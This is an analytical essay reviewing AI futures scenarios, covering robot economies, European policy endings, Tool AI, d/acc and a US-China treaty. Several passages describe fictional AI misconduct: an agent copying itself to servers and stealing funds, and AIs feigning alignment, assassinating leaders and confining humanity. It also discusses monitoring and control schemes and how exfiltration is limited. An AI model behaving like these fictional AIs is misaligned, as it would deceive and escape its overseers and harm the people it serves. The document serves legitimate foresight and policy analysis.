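In 2040 there are roughly 500 robot workers for each person alive, and world manufacturing output is over a thousand times that of 2025. Even in 2036, when resource shortages slow growth, robot labor triples, which matches the growth rate in *AI 2027*. In 2040 it grows more than sevenfold. Change is slow in Laine's story mainly because the boom starts several years later than in *AI 2027*.

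### Who owns the robots

Republicans narrowly keep the White House in 2032, after a burst of job losses to robots. In 2033 they pass the PROSPER Act, which bars robot makers from selling services such as plumbing or repairs directly to consumers. People can instead take out government loans, buy robots and apply for a license to serve one small territory, usually a state legislative district of 30,000 to 150,000 people. In Laine's example, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona buys ten plumbing robots. The robots do the plumbing and AI does the planning and accounts, but Smith counts as a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

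The scheme is meant to spread ownership, but ownership soon becomes more concentrated. Companies' robots are much alike, so free competition would drive profits to zero. Owners therefore focus on lobbying local officials not to license newcomers, and those who start with the most money and connections usually win. Social life comes to revolve around the few families with licenses, shares, property or well-paid empty jobs, and marrying into one becomes a common ambition. Many other people give up on earning and move to places where housing is extremely cheap.

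Billionaires, senior politicians and their advisers rank above these local elites. They still feel some duty to everyone else, but this fades in the late 2030s as they realize their position no longer depends on the public. They care mainly about their standing among themselves and the competition with China.

### The rest of the world

By 2036 nearly everyone in the EU lives on some kind of state payment. Interest groups have each defended their privileges against a universal basic income, so the money comes through a patronage system too complicated for people to follow without AI. Recipients earn it by taking part in elaborate cultural rituals and bureaucracies. The EU gets robots only a few years after America and China, but the delay is enough to make the EU geopolitically irrelevant.

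In 2034, China's leaders tell citizens to "eat bitterness". Living standards stay at about $37,000 a person, in 2025 dollars, while the state puts its resources into robots.

Events in North Korea then force the Chinese party to decide how to treat people it no longer needs. The North Korean regime lets much of its population starve and sterilizes the rest, except for about 10,000 officials who oversee an AI economy. After an internal power struggle, the Chinese party commits to keeping at least one billion Han Chinese alive forever, free to have children, with a living standard of about $40,000 a year. It also keeps permanent control of ideology and strategy. It holds its client states to lower standards, though it generally opposes genocide and mass starvation.

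Many poor countries do badly. Their rulers get the robots and no longer need workers or fear a revolt, the most extreme form of the intelligence curse. India, Bangladesh and Brazil close their borders to nearly all trade, ban robots and neural networks, and take in immigrants from rich countries who couldn't cope with AI. In 2036 atrocities in Venezuela cause an outcry in America. The president learns that the regime could be changed at the press of a button, and does it. Several other governments soon fall the same way.

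In 2037 America and China fire high-speed weapons at each other's unmanned factories on Mars. Before the weapons arrive, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries, and the weapons turn off their engines and miss.

### What people do all day

By 2029 most people with phones spend over six hours a day on the open internet, much of it on entertainment AI makes for them. The internet is more cheerful than it was in the early 2020s. When recommendation algorithms could choose only from human posts, they did best with angry ones, but AI can make something soothing for each user. Small groups of enthusiasts train AIs on carefully chosen art and books and produce excellent work that almost nobody else sees.

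AI also makes it easy to start a cult. A typical founder creates a wise and beautiful AI character, poses as its assistant and gets money, status and sex. The group can produce software, news and an encyclopedia that suit its beliefs in a few weeks for less than $1,000. Hundreds of thousands of these movements appear. Most have dozens to thousands of members, but an offshoot of an American megachurch gathers a few million.

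People stop admiring intellectual ability around 2030 and value charm, sociability and good manners more. By the mid-2030s hardly anyone can rise in society through their own efforts. Some ambitious people turn to virtual reality games that simulate achievement. Many ambitious young men move to countries too poor for police drones and become criminals, and many ambitious young women see the company of the rich, often through sex work, as their only way up. In the late 2030s medicine advances so far that Americans, including the people at the top, can expect to live indefinitely.

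### Why money gains and talent loses

Laine explained the economics behind this in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, seven weeks before the scenario. He starts by noting that money is hard to turn into results today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and gave it much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has easily beaten it. Talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognize and often more attached to a mission than to a salary.

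AI removes each of these obstacles. Once one AI researcher proves capable, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy and have it work on whatever they want. Money then buys results more reliably than ever. Someone who starts with only talent can't get ahead, because the rich can buy more talent than any person has. Laine doubts that governments would choose to even out wealth, citing the history book *The Great Leveler*, which found that large falls in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

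In the scenario, a wealthy person in 2027 can spend $100,000 on computing and launch about a hundred companies run by AI. Most fail, but a few find tiny markets, such as getting caterers to bid for lunch contracts at a dozen Brazilian schools, and the returns slightly beat the stock market. Two clever graduates with an idea can't compete. The robot licenses of 2033 also favor people who already have money and connections.

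Economists have reasons to doubt that labor's share of income will fall so far. According to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, wages have made up about 60% of the economy for centuries, despite all earlier automation. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* adds that capital can wipe out labor's share only if its returns stay high enough forever to cover wear and reward savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes that harder, because next year's AI reduces the value of this year's chips.

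These objections are stronger against a permanent collapse of wages than against Laine's story, in which companies go on paying people who have nothing to do. Labor's share of income could stay high for years after workers had lost their bargaining power. *Keeping capital is the challenge* raises a doubt that applies more directly. It accepts that capital will matter more, but warns that investments will keep their value only while reliable information is available. Laine's owners of 2040 no longer understand what their companies do, but they see their wealth rising and have no reason to interfere. They can have a city built in a day, but they don't steer the economy, so the scenario gives the rich less power than the essay did.

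### Was it too slow and too orderly?

Several readers thought the story was too slow. One said that AI progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that it doesn't slow. In the story, AIs do research at unprecedented speed after 2028, but they still need expensive experiments, and people stop noticing the improvement because hardly anything else is held back by a lack of intelligence. The reader expected a robot economy to grow as fast as grass within a year or two, and thought Laine was assuming it would double about once a year for decades. Laine's figures for the late 2030s show faster growth than that, so they actually disagree about when the boom starts and how much superhuman technology can speed it up. The evidence from 2026 favors an earlier start.

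Others found the world too orderly. A commenter asked why North Korea or Iran would not use nuclear weapons while they still had a chance of stopping the superpowers. The story also depends on luck to avoid an engineered pandemic. By 2030 anyone can use an illegal AI model to design a deadly virus, and the main protections are surveillance, the difficulty of laboratory work and how few people want to kill everyone. A commenter who was studying the problem wrote in March 2025 that existing models already gave patient, detailed advice on laboratory work. Another reader, by contrast, found the assassinations by cults of fired employees too extreme.

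The hardest question about the ending is why, if AIs do exactly what people want, it should matter that people no longer understand the world. In the story, each AI serves its own owner rather than humanity as a whole. Laine writes that the outcome is whatever "propagates fastest", not "the sum of human wills". A state or company that diverts resources to people grows more slowly than one that doesn't, and eventually has less influence.

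A commenter replied that kindness would slow growth so little that it would hardly matter. A simple way to check this is to assume that a state's growth rate is proportional to the share of output it reinvests. In the time a state that reinvests everything grows by a factor *F*, a state that spends a share *s* on its people grows by *F*^(1 − *s*). If *F* is a trillion, a state that spends 1% ends up about 24% smaller than the one that reinvests everything, a gap it would probably survive. A state that spends 20% ends up about 250 times smaller.

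Laine expects governments in 2040 to struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on people, which he compares to a foreign aid budget. But manufacturing output in his scenario is a thousand times larger than in 2025, so 1% of it is ten times everything the world's factories made that year. That would be enough for material comfort everywhere if governments shared it, and Laine expects this to happen within a few years, with some luck in who the leaders are.

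Laine trusts those leaders' self-image more than the public's power to make demands. Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, a history of the British campaign against slavery, argues that early opposition grew more from Britons' idea of themselves as a free people than from concern for the enslaved. Laine hopes that American leaders will want to see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilization. One reader preferred a firmer guarantee and liked the Chinese party's promise to its billion citizens. The reader suggested that Americans add a similar promise to their constitution now, while it is easier to ask for, and thought aligned AIs might enforce it better than an average president.

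## Endings without superintelligence or with several powers: the European scenarios and the Tool AI pair

In Laine's story, Europe gets its robots a few years after America and China, and that short delay leaves it with no influence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written stories in which Europe's position is one of the main things at stake. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers five possible futures with two endings each. The same year, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published two scenarios about futures that people might want. Several of these endings involve no superintelligence, and none of them leaves a single American company running the world.

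### Five stories and ten endings

The stories in the web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced systems. The same fictional companies appear throughout. FrontierAI is the American leader, OmniAI is an American company that gives away its models' weights, and UnboundAI is their main Chinese rival.

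| Story | Endings, with the year each one stops | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter (2029); Decentralised mayhem (2029) | Whether one huge training run works |
| Big AI | The agent economy (2028); Silicon blackmail (2028) | How far an American ban on open models reaches, and how Europe responds |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia (2032); Unstable pause (2031) | Whether researchers learn to detect deceptive AI |
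| Arms race | Hot war (2028); Multipolar world (2029) | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution (2032); Loss of control (2196) | Whether the AIs were only pretending to be aligned |

In Plateau, companies run out of good training data and investors lose patience. FrontierAI makes a last attempt in 2027 with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In the ending "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better, and AI stocks crash. Cheap open models still improve everyday life, Europe does well with small models for local languages, and by 2029 people treat AI as one more tool and run their own affairs much as before. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, and four months later OmniAI publishes a similar model with protections against retraining it for harm. A research collective breaks the protections,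 and ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics companies and city governments. The weights are already on the internet, so nobody can take them back. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and small companies pay AI companies to protect them from a problem the AI industry created.

In Big AI, five American companies control agents that work like digital interns. "The agent economy" begins with Washington banning the open release of large models. Brussels responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European cluster. One of the five American companies leaves the EU in protest. Growth rises modestly by late 2028 and many office workers struggle, but customers who dislike the American systems can switch to another. In "Silicon blackmail", they can't switch. Washington stops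 cloud providers, including those outside America, from hosting the training of large open models, and Brussels retaliates with steeper penalties and surprise audits. When the companies threaten to leave, Brussels refuses to yield, and within weeks they begin pausing their services. In Özcan and colleagues' PDF edition, the EU gives in, weakens its rules and presents the result as a victory.

Diplomacy depends on an accident in late 2027. An agent named Nova, which a user has told to make fast money trading cryptocurrency, copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the American military shut it down. Frightened governments pool money for alignment research, and Europe pledges 35% of the compute in its new public datacenters. America and China later agree to restrict the release of more capable models, though not their development. In "Licensed utopia",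 researchers find a way to detect deception inside a model. A treaty then lets licensed companies build AI up to a capability limit, which member countries review every year and can raise by supermajority. The companies pay a 25% tax that is shared among the treaty's members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. World economic growth reaches 7% a year, and governments shift from retraining workers to redistributing wealth. Europe has a vote, but other countries resist its proposal to keep model weights in secure public facilities.

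"Unstable pause" takes place in the same world, but without the breakthrough. Models stop reasoning in text that people can read, and foreign scientists can't study the most advanced ones because no company may release them. In July 2031 a new American president lets FrontierAI run research agents in sealed government datacenters for a year. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the trial as a sprint.

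In Arms race, both governments pool their companies' work in secret projects, and China steals FrontierAI's weights. In "Hot war", Chinese troops land in Taiwan in 2028. Software makes most military decisions because people are too slow. The story ends with America threatening a nuclear response to further strikes on its datacenters. "Multipolar world" begins with a blockade and a nuclear standoff, after which both sides pause some military AI. Inspectors can't tell hidden training from ordinary use, so governments also restrict commercial AI, and markets crash. The EU helps run the inspections and argues that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand, so it gets advanced AI of its own, under joint American and Chinese supervision. This is Europe's strongest position in the ten endings, but AI's economic benefits are frozen and many people have stopped planning careers.

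Take-off is closest to *AI 2027*. By 2030 AIs run whole organizations, and the people nominally in charge approve the AIs' recommendations. Europe has given up on building its own champion and relies heavily on open Chinese models. In "The cognitive revolution", the economy grows by more than 10% a year, most countries pay a basic income, and the AIs coordinate what amounts to a world government. They consult people regularly but also have wishes of their own, such as solving hard mathematical problems, which sometimes take resources that people want for something else. In 2032 humanity chooses to slow down and debate what kind of future it wants.

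In "Loss of control", most of the AIs were only pretending. Small drones assassinate dozens of leaders within a day, and the new leaders all want more robots. The AIs' goals conflict, so they negotiate and build a joint successor, Descendent, much as the American and Chinese AIs build Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland both advised the Centre's team, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence. A few of the AIs behind Descendent care about people, so it spares safe zones with the combined area of North America. The residents are healthy and comfortable but are not allowed to leave, and they have so little to do that birth rates collapse, leaving only 220 million people by 2196.

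That figure is plausible. If most people alive in 2032 reached the safe zones, the population would have to halve about every 31 years to match it. That corresponds to roughly one child per woman, and South Korea's fertility rate is already lower. Christiano hoped that an AI with some slight concern for people would let them live. Descendent does let them live, but the population still falls by about 97%.

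### How the team built the set

Kokotajlo's team started in the present and kept asking what would happen next. The Centre for Future Generations began with a list of 25 factors that could change important policy decisions, and kept the nine that depended least on one another. Each became a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
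- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI whose work people can no longer judge?
- Is America less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Are the weights of a very large model public?
- Have America and China both launched huge projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including America, China and the EU, agreed on binding limits?

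Nine such questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working with two or three questions at a time. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. For instance, the team ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, since governments would then have less reason to treat AI as a security priority. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten broad storylines and wrote them out year by year.

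The team left out worlds in which powerful open models are public and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these worlds plausible, but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of stories manageable. A reader who took the ten endings as a fair sample would therefore overestimate how often open models lead to disaster.

The grid also leaves most of each ending undetermined. The two published versions of "Silicon blackmail" answer the nine questions in much the same way, yet Brussels stands firm in one and yields in the other. Outside reviewers influenced some of these choices. The team consulted 20 experts from research, civil society and government, and deliberately left out people who worked directly for AI companies. It had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to war, until reviewers argued that the countries might hold back and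 stay hostile for years. The team kept both versions, whereas someone writing a single story forward would have had to choose one. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, the team also revised a Take-off ending to include more developers in more countries.

The endings of Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off differ mainly because of a fact about the technology, which is odd in stories written for decision-makers. Earlier decisions still matter. In "Unstable pause", for example, alignment research falls behind partly because governments won't share models with outside scientists. But the point where a different choice would have changed the outcome is easier to find in *AI 2027*, where it is a committee vote.

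### Is business as usual impossible?

The team draws five conclusions from the whole set. AI may speed up its own development, and a future without disruption is unlikely. Existing safety methods will come under pressure, power may concentrate among those who control chips, datacenters and models, and countries that want openness will need much stronger defenses. The Centre for Future Generations' press release makes a stronger claim than the second conclusion in its title, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The Centre adds that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, while the technology was changing within months. It asks governments for more technical expertise, faster policymaking and better foresight.

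The word "impossible" is too strong for this method. The team discarded futures that it judged irrelevant to policy, and a future in which little changes would be an obvious one to discard, so its absence from the set is not evidence against it. "A bright winter" also comes fairly close to business as usual, since AI stocks crash and most people adapt comfortably.

Later events have supported the conclusion better than the stories did. In Plateau, general-purpose agents are still unreliable in late 2026 and progress has stalled. METR's 27-hour result shows that real agents were well past that point by then. Progress could still plateau, but at a much higher level. In Take-off, AI speeds up overall progress 1.5-fold by the middle of 2026, close to the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues inferred for November.

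The more serious objection is that the team doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. In "The agent economy", Europe resists lobbying by American AI companies and loses only one of them. In "Silicon blackmail", confrontation leaves the continent struggling to keep essential services running. An official deciding whether Brussels should strictly enforce its rules against these companies would want to know which outcome is more likely.

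The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take every path seriously and discuss what could lead there. It also concedes that people judge plausibility differently. The stories are useful here even without likelihoods, because they show that Europe can withstand the confrontation only when it has a competitive model of its own, so building one first makes sense in both endings. The British Government Office for Science uses scenarios in a similar way. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* gives departments a shared set of futures for testing their policies and states that these are not predictions.

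### Tool AI

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who wrote the two scenarios in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, were more interested in what might be worth aiming for than in what governments should prepare for. They interviewed 13 contributors for each story, including Buterin and the economist Anton Korinek. Their announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, calls the stories, which both run to 2035, starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

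In the Tool AI story, people choose to scale up systems that assist them and don't act much on their own, betting that narrow tools can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The idea owes a good deal to Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre wants humanity to keep the "gates" closed to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. His essay *Keep The Future Human* proposes combining several AI and ordinary software components that people can monitor. The combined system can be general and very capable, although no single component comes close to AGI.

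A drug laboratory might work this way, with one model predicting the shapes of proteins, another summarizing research papers and a scientist choosing which compound to test. None of the parts could run the project alone. But someone could easily add a program that chooses the compound, which would turn the collection of tools into an agent. For Aguirre, a strictly controllable system is one in which people are deeply involved in what it does, so the rules would have to prevent this last step. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he relies on legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

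The Foresight Institute asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario in a podcast episode, *Anthony Aguirre on Tools or Agents?* The questions covered trade-offs, incentives, liability and whether such a future could happen. Those are the right weaknesses to test, but Aguirre was a sympathetic critic because he had contributed to the scenario and already supported its central idea. On another podcast, Clearer Thinking, he was asked whether safe superintelligence is possible and answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not."

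Incentives look like the hardest of these problems. An AI that replaces an employee can save a company the whole salary, while a tool that helps the employee saves only part of it. Liability could reverse this if companies had to pay for whatever their agents did. But liability works only if a court can still hear the case and the company can still pay. Neither would be true after a takeover, so preventing one would depend on the access limits and the international agreement.

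At the end of the Tool AI story, robots and automated factories are widespread enough that national and regional funds own shares in them and pay citizens dividends, which the scenario calls universal basic capital. Poverty remains a problem. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post liked the funds because people who can't earn wages can still have income and influence through what they own. But shares protect people only while the government respects their ownership rights, and the intelligence curse would make that less likely.

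The same commenter doubted that many people want this future. According to the launch post's scenario text, nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term, but in the commenter's survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 voters supported banning AI agents. The Foresight Institute replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as a good interim solution that would let society prepare and develop AGI later, and that they might have answered differently about a world "locked in forever".

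This reply also partly answers the strongest objection, that the world can't stay at the tool stage. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project thinks that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. If Tool AI is only a stage, the disagreement is mostly about how long it lasts. But then the story of 2035 isn't really an ending, and it leaves open who decides when to build AGI. The Tool AI world has also become harder to reach, because capable agents are already on sale. In 2025 the world could have chosen not to build them, but now governments would have to take them away from the companies that use them.

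### A world of strong defenses

The name d/acc comes from Buterin, who defines it in *d/acc* (2025) as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technology in general, especially the kinds that help people protect themselves rather than do harm. The Foresight Institute's story combines this with local cooperation and infrastructure that protects privacy. In the story, power and defenses are spread so widely that no single AI, company or state can easily dominate the rest, and this doesn't depend on keeping general AI from being built.

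The story describes everyday life in unusual detail. Neighborhoods own solar panels and batteries that earn money by selling services to the power grid and can disconnect instantly when the grid fails. Projects succeed by selling the grid something useful rather than by trying to leave it. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poorer ones stay vulnerable. Container farms and seed cooperatives back up large-scale agriculture, and scientists divide their time between universities, open-source projects and business.

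The launch-post commenter objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing days of electricity, although compressed air and pumped water are cheaper at large scale. The commenter also argued that container farms with artificial light waste a lot of energy and that most scientists would rather specialize. These objections would change how the world of 2035 looks but not the basic idea, since a town could get the same protection from a cheaper kind of storage.

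Whether the defenses arrive before the threats matters more. In the Centre's "Decentralised mayhem", AI is widely distributed and defenses are weak. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few people listen, and the attackers win for a while. A d/acc world needs people to pay for protection years before they feel any danger, so it matters that the story's batteries make money in ordinary times. Air filters and pandemic monitoring would be harder to fund this way. Kokotajlo's question to Buterin also applies here, because the defenses may have to come from AIs that don't want them to work.

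Erkers discussed combining the two paths in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). They fit together in that good tools could build good defenses. But a lasting ban on autonomous AI needs someone with the power to inspect datacenters everywhere, and d/acc is largely an attempt to avoid concentrating that much power.

The institute posted forecasting questions about milestones in both stories on the prediction site Metaculus. It also offered $5,000 for the eight people who wrote the best comments, judged on their arguments rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. That contest ended in November 2025. The questions remain open until 2030, so they can show whether the world is moving toward either scenario, but not whether people would like living in either one five years later.

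## AI 2040: a decade of capped growth under a US-China treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, describes how America and China could inspect each other's datacenters and slow AI down without trusting each other. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but a treaty delays it until 2040.

Lawfare's podcast introduced AI 2040 as a "policy roadmap", and it is also a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. The main policies are recommendations, and nearly everything else is the team's forecast of what would happen if governments adopted them. According to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries follow their interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them.

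Readers can't always tell what the team expects from what it wants. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo said he felt bad about this confusion. For example, governments in the scenario make regular payments to everyone in the 2030s, but Americans get more than foreigners because the team thought this was what America would realistically do. The team would like the payments to become equal in the long run.

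### The choice after the 2028 election

In the story, AI keeps improving through 2027 and 2028, but people still have to manage it, and the companies haven't yet automated coding. AI is the main issue in the 2028 election. The new president has five broad options:

| Plan | What America does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets the companies race through the intelligence explosion |
| C | Slows down by a few months, which is as much as its lead over China allows |
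| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and develops AI slowly for about a decade |
| S | Stops the development of new AI altogether |

The team also wrote short scenarios for the other plans. In Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because America won't let China check whether America is keeping its side of the bargain. Plan A differs mainly in that the president accepts inspections at home.

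### How the treaty works

The deal begins in 2029 with a halt to all AI development for about six months while engineers set up equipment to check compliance. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and few can make them, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC. The two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides watch the factories.

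The governments also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in datacenters that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. The governments can trace most of the others through sales records. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed sites that both can audit. Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large datacenters.

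Under the treaty, datacenters that serve customers stay private, while those that train new models publish their activity logs as the work happens, including the models' designs and alignment methods. Rival companies, foreign governments and academics can look for dangerous experiments or hidden biases. The weights stay secret, so a terrorist can use a model through a company's service but can't strip out its training to refuse dangerous requests.

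The monitoring equipment the treaty needs doesn't exist at scale, but Kokotajlo says the treaty could start without it, because inspectors could touch the chips to confirm that they are cold, and so switched off. Keeping them off would halt a lot of useful business. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that developing and making the first monitoring devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each later datacenter. There is no world regulator, so each country regulates its own companies, and the others complain, bargain or threaten when they see something they dislike.

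America gives up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo presents as a serious concession. In return, the treaty locks in part of America's lead in compute. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets most of the American companies' algorithms, which would make the concession smaller than it seems.

The most unusual part is what the team calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the treaty collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and a new race would go faster than the one they had avoided. So each country must be able to destroy the other's new datacenters. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. America could also build its new datacenters in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. Each country's troops could then seize the other's datacenters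 without attacking its home territory, though Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips first.

Rodriguez doubted that Canadians would agree to host the datacenters. Kokotajlo replied that other countries would volunteer, because hosting would bring them money and influence over AI. Mongolia, for example, otherwise has almost no part in the industry.

In the early 2030s, America and China raise the permitted level of AI ability together, stopping in the mid-2030s at AI that matches the best human experts in basically every profession. AI 2040 argues that people could still control AIs at this level. AIs from rival companies watch each one, testers keep trying to defeat the monitoring, and copying a model out through the datacenter's narrow internet connection would take decades. Companies also have no reason to switch to reasoning that people can't read, even if it would be several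 times more efficient.

Researchers use these years to find out why their training sometimes produces dishonest AIs, then fix the training or redesign the models. Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of this work could produce AIs that are honest in every situation people can test. Billions of copies of these AIs would then look for methods that also work in untested situations, and the pause would continue if they failed.

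### Why ten years and not fifty

Alexander argues against a much longer delay, even if alignment is very hard, because several dangers grow with time. The first is that treaties collapse. The American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The second danger is that China could hide all of the missing 1.5% of chips and use them to train a military AI. The team calculates that this hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which seems plausible. *AI 2027* assumed that a site with 5% of the compute would do research about 5% as fast. On that rule, a year of work at full speed would take 67 years with 1.5% of the compute. If speed instead rose with the square root of compute, it would take about eight years. The hidden project could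 also copy the published research, which would help it a lot, but the open projects can adjust their pace to stay ahead.

Third, chips and algorithms improve every year. Training that needs a city-sized datacenter today may eventually need only a university's computers, and then no inspector could find every dangerous project. Alexander adds, in a point left out of the main text, that delaying AI also leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

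These arguments give stronger reasons to reject a fifty-year delay than to choose ten years in particular. The arms treaties lasted about three times as long as the planned delay, and chip inspectors might do as well as missile inspectors. Kokotajlo said the team's modeling gave an optimum not far from ten years, which is also "a nice round number". He would favor something more like Plan S if he came to believe such deals could last for decades.

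### Robots, chips and permits

The pause stops AIs from getting smarter, but companies can keep making more of them. Kokotajlo compares these AIs to an artificial population that can do everything people can. Unlike the human population, which grows slowly, this one grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. At first the AIs do only desk work and make little difference to overall growth. Once they outnumber human workers, the whole economy grows at close to their rate.

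The treaty countries find this growth alarming. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-run industry to zones that all parties monitor, unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, which grow without limits. They also cap each year's production of robots and chips at four times the previous year's.

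In 2032, America's cap is 80 million robots and chips equivalent to five billion of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. Denain and Rivière thought the world might plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If output then quadrupled each year, it would reach 80 to 160 million a year by the end of 2032. So America would have trouble reaching its robot cap unless many of the machines were simpler than humanoids.

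Companies need a permit costing around $200,000 for each robot. One reader of the scenario expected a higher price. A robot that works nearly around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves about $250,000 a year, so the permit pays for itself in ten months. But 80 million robots could do the work of about 400 million employees, more than twice the American workforce, and the last few million would replace much cheaper labor. At $5 an hour, the permit would take about five years to pay off. The price therefore looks reasonable if robots have already driven wages far down by 2032, and too low otherwise.

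Dividing the cap between countries would be difficult. If each country's limit depended on the robots it already had, the treaty would lock in China's large lead in robot production. An equal limit per person would still allow China four times as many robots as America. The reader also expected American politicians to demand limits before 2032, because many workers would lose their jobs before then. The reader suggested leaving the robot cap out of the original treaty.

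### Does the growth add up?

A footnote in *AI 2040* puts world growth in the 2030s at "200x orders of magnitude", which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement rightly said couldn't be correct. The team evidently meant that the world economy becomes about 200 times larger, since the same footnote says that the average person also becomes about 200 times richer. The average yearly growth over ten years is then

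200^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

The yearly rates in the story are higher than the average. The American economy grows by about 85% a year around 2032 and 2033, then by a little over 80% a year until 2039. Eight years of 80% growth would multiply it by 110. If the world economy kept roughly the same pace after growing about 35% in each of the first two years, it would reach 200 times its starting size. With a slower start, such as 10% in 2030 and 30% in 2031, it would still reach more than 150 times that size. The average and the yearly rates are consistent as long as the boom starts early.

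The countries aim for at most one doubling a year, a rate that would have produced roughly a thousandfold increase over the decade. At the 7.6-month doubling time in *AI 2027*, the world economy would grow 200-fold in just under five years.

Output grows more slowly than the number of robots because land, ore and electricity don't quadruple every year. If output rose with the square root of the number of robots and chips, quadrupling both would double output, which is about what AI 2040 depicts.

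Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, accepts for the sake of argument that the technology arrives but still finds the economic case weak, so he doubts the policy recommendations that depend on it. The pause at human level answers one standard objection, because the *AI 2040* economy doesn't depend on guesses about what a superintelligence could invent. It needs only AIs that do human work faster and for less money. Weak links could still slow growth if people had to do some essential tasks, and the story assumes that almost no such tasks remain.

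### The citizen's dividend

Governments share the permit revenue with citizens as a dividend. Eighty million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each American, excluding revenue from chip permits. Alexander puts the first payment at $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the story's growth rates. In those two years the dividend rises 64-fold, while the cap allows chip production to rise 16-fold and the economy only a little more than triples. American output per person is about $90,000 a year today. If it rose 19-fold by 2035, as the yearly rates imply, it would reach about $1.7 million. The dividend would use nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing to build new factories. Binder's estimates suggest that automated industry using existing methods couldn't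 grow by 80% a year even if only half of its output went to people.

The most likely explanation is the price adjustment. The dividend's value depends on compute, and most other goods become extremely cheap, so converting the payment into today's dollars gives a very large number. National statistics might count the same goods very differently. People with $1.6 million can buy almost any ordinary product, but the figure is a poor guide to their share of the economy.

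The dividend leaves people exposed to Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, because much of the government's revenue comes from permits for machines. Kokotajlo recognizes the problem and proposes combining the dividend with public information about how companies train their AIs, and with AI tools that help voters supervise politicians. These would make it easier to notice a government turning against its citizens, but outside elections they would give citizens little leverage over a government that ignored them.

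### When 8% of Americans have jobs

The share of Americans with paid work falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036 or 2037, as people lose or leave their jobs. Kokotajlo expects some jobs to survive because customers care that a person does them, as with handmade objects.

Most people feel extremely wealthy. Robots have built new apartment buildings, so anyone who wants a nice home can have one. AIs have cured various diseases. The zones keep the strangest factories away from people's houses. Dozens of companies in many countries sell AIs of similar quality, and regulators make them disclose what went into each one, like the ingredients on a food label.

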